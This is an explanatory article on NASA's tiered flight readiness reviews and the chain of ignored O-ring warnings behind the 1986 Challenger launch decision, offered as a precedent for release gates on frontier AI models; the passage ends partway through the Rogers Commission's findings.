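# NASA flight readiness reviews and the Challenger launch decision as a precedent for AI release decisions

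## How NASA decides that a vehicle may fly

At a flight readiness review, a formal meeting before each NASA launch, the people responsible for each part of the mission certify that it is ready to fly. On launch day, each responsible person also states whether the launch may proceed, in a roll call known as the go/no-go poll. On 28 January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after completing its whole review procedure, although engineers at the company that built the booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold. Seven people died. The case comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, must similarly decide whether to release a powerful system with incomplete test evidence and under schedule pressure. The AI counterpart of a launch approval is a release gate, which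 bars a developer from deploying a model until the model meets stated conditions and a named person or body approves.

### The four levels of a shuttle review

NASA reviewed each shuttle flight from the bottom up. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described four levels, with Level I at the top. The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, a senior official at headquarters, started the process with a directive that set the date of the final review and the schedule for the earlier steps.

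At Level IV, each contractor that built a part of the shuttle certified in writing that its part was ready to fly and sent the certification to Level III. Level III consisted of the NASA project managers for the boosters, the engines and the other elements, who worked at the Johnson Space Center in Houston and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Marshall then held a presentation for its director. The Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where the shuttles took off, ran its own Level III review of the launch support equipment, chaired by its director.

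Next, the projects reported to the programme manager at Johnson, who was Level II. Each project endorsed the Certificate of Flight Readiness, a signed statement that a vehicle and its supporting systems are ready for launch. The endorsement stated that the project had finished building, assembling, testing and checking its element, and it included the contractor's certification that design and performance were up to standard. By signing, a project manager therefore confirmed both that the planned work was complete, which anyone can check against a list, and that the hardware was good enough, which takes engineering judgement. The contractor made that judgement first.

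The Associate Administrator chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. NASA's chief engineer, the programme manager, the directors and project managers of the three centres, and senior people from the contractors took part. Approval at this level could be conditional. On 15 January 1986, Jesse Moore, then the Associate Administrator, held the Level I review for Challenger's last flight. Eight days later he issued a directive declaring the mission ready to fly, provided that open work was closed out, the remaining action items were completed and the countdown was satisfactory.

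The Mission Management Team oversaw those conditions. It was responsible for the shuttle's readiness from 48 hours before launch until the crew had left the vehicle after landing and ground staff had made it safe. One day before launch, the team held a structured meeting, called L-1, to close the remaining work, discuss new or continuing anomalies, and hear a weather briefing for the launch site and the overseas emergency landing sites. Between these milestones, officials at Levels I and II encouraged people to report any new problem.

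The burden of proof fell on the party that wanted to fly. Robert Lund, vice president of engineering at the booster contractor Morton Thiokol, told the Presidential Commission that his company had always had to defend its readiness in front of Marshall. But each level of review mostly passed endorsements up to the next. The paperwork for all the reviews before Challenger's last flight was several inches thick, and senior managers could hardly redo that much engineering in a conference. They depended on the levels below to pick out the few items that deserved debate.

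### One open problem on its way up

An invented example shows which items those should be. Suppose a booster steers with a hydraulic arm that swivels its nozzle. After a flight, the contractor's engineers find in the data that the arm once responded half a second late. The booster has no second arm, and a shuttle that cannot steer will break up. The arm is therefore in Criticality 1, NASA's label for a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew.

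The Level III project manager now places a launch constraint on the next flight. A launch constraint is an open problem that should block launch until engineers resolve it or managers accept a reason for flying anyway. Tests then show that the arm lags only when gusts force it into large corrections. It keeps up in winds of up to 15 knots, but the written requirement is 25 knots. A redesign would take a year.

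So the project asks for a waiver, which is formal permission to fly hardware that does not meet a requirement. It justifies the request by saying that the shuttle will launch only in light wind. To ensure this, the 15-knot limit has to go into the launch commit criteria, the written limits on conditions such as temperature and wind that must be met for a launch to go ahead.

The contractor should report the late response in its certification rather than leave others to discover it. The project manager should pass up the constraint, the waiver and the reasoning behind it. The programme manager at Level II sees all the elements together, and might notice that the next payload is heavier and will make the arm work harder even in a light wind. The Associate Administrator at Level I needs to know that the flight depends on a waiver for a part with no backup, but does not need the test curves.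 If the wind then blows at 17 knots on launch day, the launch is "no-go" without further argument about the arm.

The main weakness of this scheme is the waiver. A constraint stops a launch by itself, but a waived constraint helps only if someone who might object learns of it. In the shuttle program, the same manager could impose a constraint and waive it. The booster project manager imposed one and then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight. The Presidential Commission found that neither Level I nor Level II managers knew about the constraint or the waivers.

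### The procedure today

NASA kept its tiered reviews for as long as the shuttle flew. In the programme's later years, according to the news site NASASpaceflight, individual departments held their own reviews about a month before a mission, with some presentations running to several hundred pages. A programme-wide review followed, then an agency-level review that ended in a poll. If any review ended in a "no go", managers could reconvene for a repeat session called a delta review.

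Today the details depend on what is flying. NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005), a directive the agency revalidated in April 2025, sets out four steps for uncrewed spacecraft launched on commercial rockets.

| Step | Time before launch | Who leads it | What a "yes" permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicle readiness review | About 30 to 60 days | Manager of the Launch Services Program | Joining spacecraft and rocket |
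| Flight readiness review | 3 to 12 days | NASA launch manager | Final launch preparations |
| Launch readiness review | 1 day at the latest | Director for Launch Services, or the programme manager as delegate | Starting the countdown |
| Final commit-to-launch poll | About 5 minutes | NASA launch manager | The last, terminal part of the countdown |

Officials sign the Certificate of Flight Readiness at the end of the launch readiness review. The signatories are the manager of the Launch Services Program, the spacecraft's mission director, the launch manager, the rocket company's representative and an official of the launch range. The programme's independent technical authorities, who are engineers and safety specialists outside the project's chain of command, also sign. The power to certify formally belongs to an associate administrator at headquarters, who delegates it to the Director for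 Launch Services, who delegates the signature to the programme manager.

NASA's *Meeting & Review Schedule* also lists a safety and mission success review about a month before launch. The agency's safety office and chief engineer chair this review to assess the mission independently of the project team that wants to fly it.

The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope went through the last stages of this sequence in the summer of 2026. Managers from NASA, the telescope project and the rocket company SpaceX held the flight readiness review on 21 August (NASA, 2026). A week later, after the launch readiness review, NASA announced that the telescope was "go" for launch (NASA, 2026).

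Astronauts bound for the International Space Station fly on vehicles that private companies build and operate, and here the certificate does more work. Under NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021), the company asserts that its vehicle is ready and the agency has to substantiate the assertion before it signs. The certificate attests four things:

- the company produced, assembled and tested the actual vehicle within approved limits;
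- the mission asks nothing of the system beyond what NASA has certified it to do;
- the personnel have the training and certification that the mission needs;
- all aspects of the system are ready.

The manager of the Commercial Crew Program chairs a first review, and an associate administrator chairs a second one for the whole agency. For a test flight, the second review's board includes NASA's chief engineer, chief medical officer and head of safety, the directors of three space centres, and the company's manager. Presenters must report unfinished work, exceptions to the endorsements and any formal dissent, meaning a recorded objection that goes to a higher level for decision. Before the meeting ends, the chair polls the board for agreement and calls for discussion of the dissents.

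Under the crew plan, reviewers focus on what has changed since the last certification and on the findings from the previous flight. NASA does not expect them to reopen most of the original requirements, which is sensible because nobody could recertify a whole spacecraft every few months. It also means that a hazard managers have accepted once is likely to stay accepted unless someone brings new evidence against it.

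### Weighing evidence and confirming status

At a flight readiness review, reviewers weigh evidence about whether a vehicle is ready to fly. NASA's systems engineering requirements (NASA, 2023) list what must be done before the review begins, including resolving failures from earlier flights and tests and updating the list of single points of failure. The review must then establish that the hardware is acceptably safe, that the reviewers have examined the open items and waivers, and that the remaining risk from them is acceptable. These criteria include no numerical threshold, so the reviewers have to decide what counts as acceptable.

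Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, shows how NASA makes this decision. In February, after a fuelling test, engineers found a fault in the rocket's helium system, and technicians fixed it by replacing a seal. The flight readiness review took place on 12 March. Lori Glaze, one of the mission's leaders, told reporters that all the teams had polled "go" (Michigan Public, 2026). The approval was conditional, as Moore's had been, because the launch date depended on finishing the remaining work, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026). A photograph in NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Review Certification Signing* (2026) shows Glaze signing the certification while Amit Kshatriya, the agency's associate administrator, looks on.

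Kshatriya had asked the meeting whether anyone had concerns or disagreed. In KWBU's *Artemis II leaders unanimously vote to move forward with mission in April* (2026), John Honeycutt, who chaired the Mission Management Team, said that "a little bit of quiet time" followed and nobody dissented. When reporters pressed him on the odds, he said that new rockets have historically succeeded about half the time and that he thought Artemis II was in a much better position than that. But the managers deliberately did not put a probability on the mission, because the rocket had flown only once before and they had so little data. So a board of senior people judged the risk to be acceptable without stating how large it was. That may be the honest course after a single flight, but it leaves an outsider with little to check beyond the quality of the argument.

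The launch-day poll, unlike the earlier reviews, checks only whether each system is at that moment in the state the reviews assumed. The Mission Management Team has finished its final review by then. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026) reported that Kshatriya said at a briefing two days before the Artemis II launch that the team had found no issue that would prevent it. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) record a unanimous "go" in the launch director's poll at 6:22 p.m. on 1 April. The final ten minutes of the count began at 6:25, under computer control, and the rocket lifted off at 6:35. The poll does not require anyone to debate several hundred pages of test results, and there would be no time to do so.

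The poll can still stop a launch. At 5 p.m. that day the range had a problem communicating with the flight termination system, which lets engineers on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course. Without assurance that the system would work, the launch was "no-go". Engineers devised and ran a test to verify it, and resolved the matter by 5:15. They gathered this new evidence during the countdown, so the review and the poll are not entirely separate. But they knew exactly which question they had to answer, because the requirement for a working termination system had been set before the fault occurred.

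NASA deliberately leaves less room for judgement as liftoff approaches. The Launch Services directive forbids anyone to waive a mandatory launch constraint once the terminal count has started. On Artemis II, any problem that stopped the clock after the automated launch sequencer took over would have ended the launch attempt for the day.

Leaving late problems to the management team works well for a gust of wind or a faulty radio link. It works less well when an engineer concludes, after the review is over, that the vehicle was never shown to be safe in the conditions now forecast. Such a doubt needs a review, but by then only the management team is left to consider it, during the countdown. Thiokol's engineers, for example, met to discuss the cold and Challenger's booster seals at about 2:30 p.m. on the day before the launch.

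## How Challenger was launched with a known defect

Thiokol's engineers had met to discuss the seals in the field joints of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Thiokol sent each motor from Utah by rail in segments, and workers at Kennedy stacked four of them. A field joint is where two segments meet. The tang, which is the bottom edge of the upper segment, slides into the clevis, a slot in the top edge of the lower segment. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, run around the booster inside the joint and close the gap between the tang and the inner wall of the clevis. The primary O-ring is nearer the burning fuel, and the secondary O-ring behind it is the backup.

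### A seal that had to close in a fraction of a second

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explained that the design relied on ignition pressure to push the rubber rings into place. Workers packed putty between the insulation of the two segments to keep hot gas off the rings. When the motor ignited, the gas would push the putty against the air behind it, and the compressed air would force the primary ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the gas would push the secondary ring into the gap in the same way.

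The ring had to move early because the same pressure also widened the gap. As the motor filled with gas, the tang and the inner wall of the clevis bent apart, and the gap was fully open about 0.6 seconds after ignition. If the ring moved late, it had to seal a wider gap, and hot gas might already be streaming past it.

Thiokol adapted the joint from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. The Titan joint had one O-ring, and tightly fitting insulation kept most of the gas away from it. Thiokol used two rings with only putty in front of them, so they had to withstand most of the pressure. The second ring also required a longer tang, which bent more easily. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly for its low cost, although the agency's evaluators ranked the company last of four bidders on design and development. The selection officials did praise the double ring, which let workers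 check for leaks by pumping gas into the space between the two seals.

### The 1977 test and the objections at Marshall

In 1977, engineers tested the strength of the steel case by filling it with water and raising the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The case held, but instruments at the joint showed it opening, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would press the joint more tightly shut. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, later put the movement at up to 0.052 inch at the primary ring, almost a fifth of the ring's thickness.

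Thiokol reported the result to Marshall but did not think it would cause significant problems, and scheduled no further tests to settle the matter. Marshall's engineers disagreed. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. In the first, dated January 1978, they called proper sealing of the joint "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". In the second, a year later, they rejected Thiokol's defence of the design as "completely unacceptable" and warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the steel altogether.

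The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo. Thiokol apparently never received copies, but George Hardy, who then managed the booster project at Marshall, received the second memo. Ray also took the data to two O-ring manufacturers in February 1979. Officials at one, Precision Rubber Products, told him that the gap was larger than any they had dealt with and that NASA should consider a different type of seal.

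In 1980, a NASA committee assessing the whole shuttle before its first flight examined the joint again. It recommended full-scale tests, including motor firings with the fuel at temperatures from 40 to 90 °F. Programme officials replied that the tests already done or planned were sufficient.

### Erosion in flight and the loss of the backup

The shuttle first flew in April 1981. On its second flight, STS-2, that November, hot gas burned away 0.053 inch of a primary ring in a field joint of the right booster. Nobody had expected the gas to touch the rings. Engineers call this kind of damage erosion, and NASA never found deeper erosion on any field-joint primary ring it recovered. Managers did not mention the damage in the Level I review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

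At the time, NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R on its list of critical parts. The R stood for "redundant", meaning that there was a backup. But the entry also included a warning that nobody could verify that the secondary ring would work as a backup once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted what Ray had concluded five years earlier. On 17 December they removed the R, which made the joint Criticality 1.

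The new label meant the boosters broke a programme rule that flight systems must be able to survive a failure, so NASA needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the launch of STS-6. Two officials at Johnson said NASA had approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied this, and told the Commission that people in the programme had considered the boosters one of the "least worrisome things" they had.

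Several of the managers who worked under the new label still believed that the joint nearly always had two working seals, although officially it had only one that could be relied on. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, explained that the joint would lack a backup only if the parts fit unusually badly and the primary ring also failed after the joint had already rotated. Hardy shared this view, as did Lawrence Mulloy, who took over the booster project in November 1982. Neither the critical items list nor the waiver contains any such qualification.

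The damage returned in February 1984, when flight 41-B came back with erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the motor meets its exhaust nozzle. To justify the next flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas coming through a hole in the putty could burn away at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inch removed had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The predicted worst case was therefore 0.005 inch less than the tested damage, a margin of about 5 per cent. Marshall's staff recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", and at the Level I review on 30 March 1984 NASA accepted that some erosion might occur.

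Mulloy later described the margin as wide. In other tests, a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch missing, more than twice the 0.053 inch lost on STS-2. But at the hearings, Alton Keel of the Commission reminded him that managers had based their case on lower figures, 0.090 and 0.095 inch, when they briefed the readiness reviews.

Part of the damage came from the leak check. Because putty could hold pressure by itself and hide a faulty O-ring, workers raised the pressure of the check in steps from 50 to 200 psi. The higher pressure made more holes in the putty, and in flight those holes focused hot gas on the O-rings. In the nozzle joints, 12 per cent of flights had O-ring damage after a check at 50 psi, compared with 88 per cent after a check at 200 psi. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

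### Cold weather and a ring that never sealed

Flight 51-C took off on 24 January 1985 after a severe cold spell in Florida, with its O-rings at 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest temperature of any flight until then. For the first time, hot gas got past the primary ring of a field joint, which engineers call blow-by. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, found the grease between the rings blackened "just like coal", over an arc of 80 degrees in one booster and 110 degrees in the other.

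Boisjoly considered this far more serious than the earlier erosion. When a jet of gas strikes a ring already pressed into the gap, it removes some of the ring's surface. If the ring has not yet sealed, gas flows around it and strips the rubber much faster, so the ring must close the gap before too much of the rubber burns away.

In February, Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that it could happen again on the next flight. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature to the review at the shuttle projects office. By the Level I review on 21 February, the analysis had become a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart justified the risk partly by citing the joint's redundancy, although NASA had stopped classifying the joint as redundant two years earlier.

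Thiokol then measured how cold affects the rubber. Engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart at about the rate at which the joint opens, and watched whether the ring followed the metal. At 100 °F it stayed in contact. At 75 °F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 °F it had still not touched the metal again after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. The joint opens in 0.6 seconds, so even the 75 °F result was four times too slow. At 75 °F and below, the rubber could not spring back fast enough to follow the metal, and the seal depended on gas pressure pushing the ring into the gap in time.

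Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, sent these results to Marshall in August 1985 with an estimate of when the secondary ring would work as a backup. The ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. It would then become less likely to seal, with only a slight chance after 0.33 seconds.

By then a ring had failed completely in warm weather. In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in April at 75 °F. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, almost double the calculated maximum of 0.090 inch. Mulloy explained that the calculation applied only to a ring that sealed. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inch but had held.

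In July, Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee placed the launch constraint that Mulloy later waived for the six flights before Challenger's last. He testified that the constraint required him to examine the latest damage before each flight and show that it was within past experience and test results. Russell said he had not known of any formal constraint on this problem. He understood the term to mean that no shuttle could launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control.

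The constraint covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not placed one on the field joint too, since the failed prediction for the nozzle joint cast doubt on the same kind of prediction for the field joint. Mulloy answered that the erosion of a secondary ring was new. He also believed that the weaker 100 psi leak check had let a faulty ring through, and the field joints already received the 200 psi check.

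Boisjoly drew the opposite conclusion about the field joint. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the same thing could happen in a field joint, and that it would then be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. He warned that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem.

On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and recommended faster work on a solution. They also advised that it was safe to keep flying as long as the joints were clean, passed the 200 psi leak check and squeezed the rings properly.

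Lund announced a task force the next day. Thiokol soon had 43 ideas for a new field joint, but the work went slowly. Robert Ebeling, who managed the ignition system, began his 1 October report with "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the effort while other departments resisted it. He came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the joint, and he told other task force members so. He later told a commissioner that he had raised this concern, but "unfortunately, not to the right people."

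Flights kept returning with damaged seals. The Commission listed seven flights before Challenger's last on which field-joint rings showed damage.

| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Damage to field-joint rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70 °F | Erosion |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57 °F | Erosion |
| 41-C | April 1984 | 63 °F | Signs of heat |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70 °F | Erosion |
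| 51-C | January 1985 | 53 °F | Erosion and blow-by, in two joints |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75 °F | Blow-by, in two joints |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58 °F | Erosion |

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for a long time. Nobody had fixed the joint, but Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem. When asked why he had proposed closure at that point, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's motor project, sent the closure request to Marshall on 10 December.

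Marshall's tracking staff noted Thiokol's request on 18 December and marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor at Marshall, testified that they had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake. Mulloy said this mistake was why the constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. His account does not fully fit the dates, because the Level I review took place on 15 January, eight days before the problem was marked as closed, when the tracking report showed only that the request had arrived.

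### The afternoon of 27 January

NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch three times when the crew boarded on the morning of 27 January. A faulty hatch handle delayed the launch until crosswinds at the emergency landing runway exceeded the limit, and managers called off the attempt at 12:36 p.m. They planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning and asked everyone to report any constraints, but nobody reported one involving the boosters.

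At about 1 p.m. Wear asked a Thiokol manager, Boyd Brinton, whether the company was worried about the cold, given what had happened on 51-C. Brinton phoned colleagues in Utah. At 2 p.m. the Mission Management Team heard that the temperature would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about –5 °C) for some 11 hours. The team discussed drains, emergency showers and the fire suppression system, but not the O-rings.

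Half an hour later, Ebeling gathered the engineers in Utah. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, Thiokol engineers had been discussing problems with the joints, especially in cold weather, for years. Ebeling recalled that they were adamant. The forecast temperature was far below any at which the boosters had flown, and below what Thiokol had qualified them for.

He called McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald got a forecast of 22 °F around 6 a.m. and 26 °F at launch time. He told his colleagues in Utah to involve Lund and to recommend a minimum launch temperature. He wanted this to be an engineering decision, "not a program management decision". He then asked Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy to arrange a conference call.

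On a first call, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol advised delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon of the next day. Two Marshall managers understood this differently. Lovingood took it as a recommendation to delay, and suggested that Marshall's director, William Lucas, join the next call and that someone alert Arnold Aldrich, the Level II programme manager. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the shuttle projects office and was Mulloy's superior, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. At about 7 p.m. he and Mulloy went to Lucas's motel room and told him about the concern and the coming call. Reinartz did not recall mentioning Lovingood's suggestion that Lucas join it. He confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

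### Thiokol's advice and NASA's reply

The second call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people in Utah, at Marshall and at Kennedy. Thiokol had faxed its charts, some handwritten. Boisjoly explained that cold hardens rubber, so pressing the ring into the gap would be like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He said the cold would also thicken the grease, and that both effects would delay the primary ring from sealing, perhaps beyond the short period in which the secondary ring could still take over.

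Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, but he could say only that the cold was a move "away from goodness". Another participant pointed out that flight 61-A had suffered blow-by at 75 °F, which suggested that temperature was not the cause. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware himself and that the blow-by on 51-C was much worse. The participants left flights without damage out of the comparison, an omission that the Commission and later analysts discussed.

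Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch until the O-rings were at 53 °F or warmer. That was their temperature on the coldest previous shuttle flight, when gas had got past a ring. Lund had no evidence that the seal would fail at 52 °F, but his engineers did not know how much colder the rings could safely get.

Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who formally gave him recommendations, for his view. Kilminster said that he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice. Mulloy then argued that NASA had been flying since 1982 on the understanding that one ring might have to seal the joint by itself, and that nothing in Thiokol's data changed that. He testified that the participants also discussed two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30 °F. When Ride questioned him, he agreed that those tests had used a laboratory device and not an actual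 joint.

Hardy, by then Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, told Thiokol that he was "appalled" by its recommendation. By his account, he said "somewhat appalled" and was referring to the company's interpretation of the data. He also said that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

Mulloy's best-known remark from that night is usually quoted as "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that people had taken them out of context. He also doubted that they had gone over the phone line to Utah, because he had met nobody outside Kennedy who had heard them. He said his point was that the launch commit criteria contained no limit for joint temperature, and Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. With a limit of 53 °F, he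 said, the shuttle might have to wait until April. He wanted to know whether the data supported such a drastic rule.

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer off the line. Just before the Utah group muted its phones, McDonald urged him to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the primary. Hardy took this as an argument for launching, but McDonald spent the next half hour arguing for delay.

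### The caucus

The discussion was meant to last five minutes but took thirty. According to Boisjoly, Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers once more, but stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried again to persuade them, using photographs of the blackened grease. He recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching at any point that evening.

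Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat" and decide as a manager. Four managers made the final decision: Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, the head of Thiokol's space division. They agreed that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that if it failed, the secondary ring was in position and would seal.

Neither reason removed the engineers' doubt. The first came from tests in which 0.125 inch was cut out of a ring, about 2.4 times the loss on STS-2. Those tests measured how much missing rubber a ring could tolerate, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would move too late to seal the joint. The second reason relied on the backup ring, which NASA had stopped counting as a backup in its critical items list in 1982.

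Lund and Mason remembered a calm, rational discussion that had to end in a judgement call. Mason said that the comments from Hardy and Mulloy had made little difference to his thinking, but Lund testified that the usual roles had switched that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His team looked for a way to prove that the motor would not work and found none. He said that he recognised the reversal only several days later.

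Boisjoly had felt the same pressure from the comments on the call. He agreed with a colleague who had said that they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to him that they could never have proved the seals would fail, because five of the six field joints on Challenger's boosters held. Boisjoly still accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. Hardy thought that the discussion was like many others before earlier flights and that anyone had been free to speak.

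At Kennedy, meanwhile, McDonald was challenging Mulloy and Reinartz. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only for temperatures from 40 to 90 °F. Mulloy replied that the 40 °F limit referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55 °F. McDonald called this "asinine" because such a large mass of fuel insulates itself well. The booster could sit for hours at 100 degrees below zero and the average would fall only a few degrees. He said he could see why NASA questioned the 53 °F limit, but not how it could accept a recommendation to fly below 40 °F.

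At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read a new rationale from a handwritten note. He said that the cold remained a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later said he left the room feeling "badly defeated". Hardy asked Thiokol to put the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster's signed fax arrived at about 11:45 p.m.

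McDonald kept objecting after the call ended. He told the NASA managers that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions for which Thiokol had qualified the motor. He also urged them to wait because there was ice on the launch pad and rough seas were driving away the booster recovery ships. The managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

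### The people who did not know

Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich at around 11:30 p.m. and passed on two of the three concerns. They discussed the ships and, briefly, the ice, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy said this was because the seals were a Level III matter that his project had resolved, and because the launch violated no launch commit criterion and needed no waiver.

Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, found this hard to accept. He said that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had told Lucas. At about 5 a.m., he and Reinartz had reported to Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the two sides had settled it. Lucas saw the fax. He also learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching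 below 53 °F. He did not inform Aldrich or Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator at Level I, because he was not in their reporting line and thought the issue was closed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy Space Center director Richard Smith all said they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Thomas was sure he would not have launched if he had known about the 53 °F advice. The Commission found that the astronauts discussed the temperature and the ice at their weather briefing, but nobody told them of any concern about what the cold might do to the shuttle.

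Managers spent much of the night dealing with ice on the launch pad. Workers had left water trickling through the pad's pipes to keep them from freezing, and the wind had spread it over the launch tower, where it froze. At the Mission Management Team's 9 a.m. meeting, a representative of Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, said Rockwell could not assure that flying was safe, because nobody knew where the ice would go at ignition. Aldrich took this as a reservation, not a "no-go". NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich let the countdown continue, with extra time for the ice to melt. The Commission determined that ice on the pad did not cause the accident.

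The ice inspectors also carried an infrared thermometer. Between 7 and 9 a.m. they measured about 25 °F on the left booster and about 8 °F near the bottom of the right one. They did not report the readings, because no launch commit criterion covered surface temperature.

### Seventy-three seconds

The ice team finished its last inspection at 11:15 a.m. During the final hold in the countdown, the crew and every member of the launch team gave their "go". Challenger lifted off at 11:38. The air temperature was 36 °F (2 °C), 15 °F colder than at any earlier launch. Investigators later calculated that the field joints had been as cold as 28 °F, give or take 5 °F.

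The joint leaked at once. Film from the launch pad shows a puff of grey smoke near the lowest field joint of the right booster 0.678 seconds after ignition. Eight darker puffs followed in the next two seconds, about as often as the joint flexed. The Commission inferred from their colour and density that hot gas was burning the grease, the insulation and the O-rings. The smoke then disappeared, and for almost a minute nobody watching the flight saw any sign of trouble.

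A small flame appeared at the same joint at 58.8 seconds and grew within half a second into a steady plume. The airflow bent it towards the external tank, which held the liquid hydrogen and oxygen for the main engines. At 64.7 seconds the flame broke through the tank's wall and hydrogen began to escape. At about 72 seconds the lower strut that held the booster to the tank came away, and the booster swung round on its upper attachment. A second later the bottom of the hydrogen tank dropped off, the booster struck the tank higher up, and the fuel burned almost explosively. The force of the air tore Challenger apart at 46,000 feet, while it was moving at nearly twice the speed of sound.

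The crew had no way to escape while the boosters were firing. The seven who died were Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Ronald McNair, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who was to give lessons from orbit.

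## The Rogers Commission's explanation: warnings that never reached the people deciding

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was an independent body that President Reagan appointed to find the probable cause of the accident and recommend corrections. It is usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers. Few people disputed that the leaking field joint was the physical cause. The Commission's *Report to the President* (1986), published on 6 June, treated the decision to launch as a second, contributing cause. It concluded that the people who made the decision did not know about the recent history of the O-rings, Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

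According to the Commission, the warnings did not reach the people deciding, mainly Moore at Level I, Aldrich at Level II and Thomas, the launch director. In its view, NASA had a procedure that could have stopped the launch, but the reasons for stopping it did not go above Level III.

### Four findings on the decision

The Commission's first finding was that the readiness reviews had not flagged the growing doubts about the joint. Kilminster signed Thiokol's certificate for the boosters on 9 January, and he and Mulloy signed the endorsement on 15 January. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in either document. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" and that the review records would show it. The Commission called the gap between his testimony and the records disturbing.

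Aldrich had searched the records himself and found that the reporting had become less detailed over two years. In 1984, Marshall gave the review for flight 41-C some figures on erosion. A year later Marshall referred back to those figures, and from then on it said only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. Marshall had also stopped treating erosion as an anomaly, and erosion never entered the shuttle programme's log of anomalies that Level II had to close out formally.

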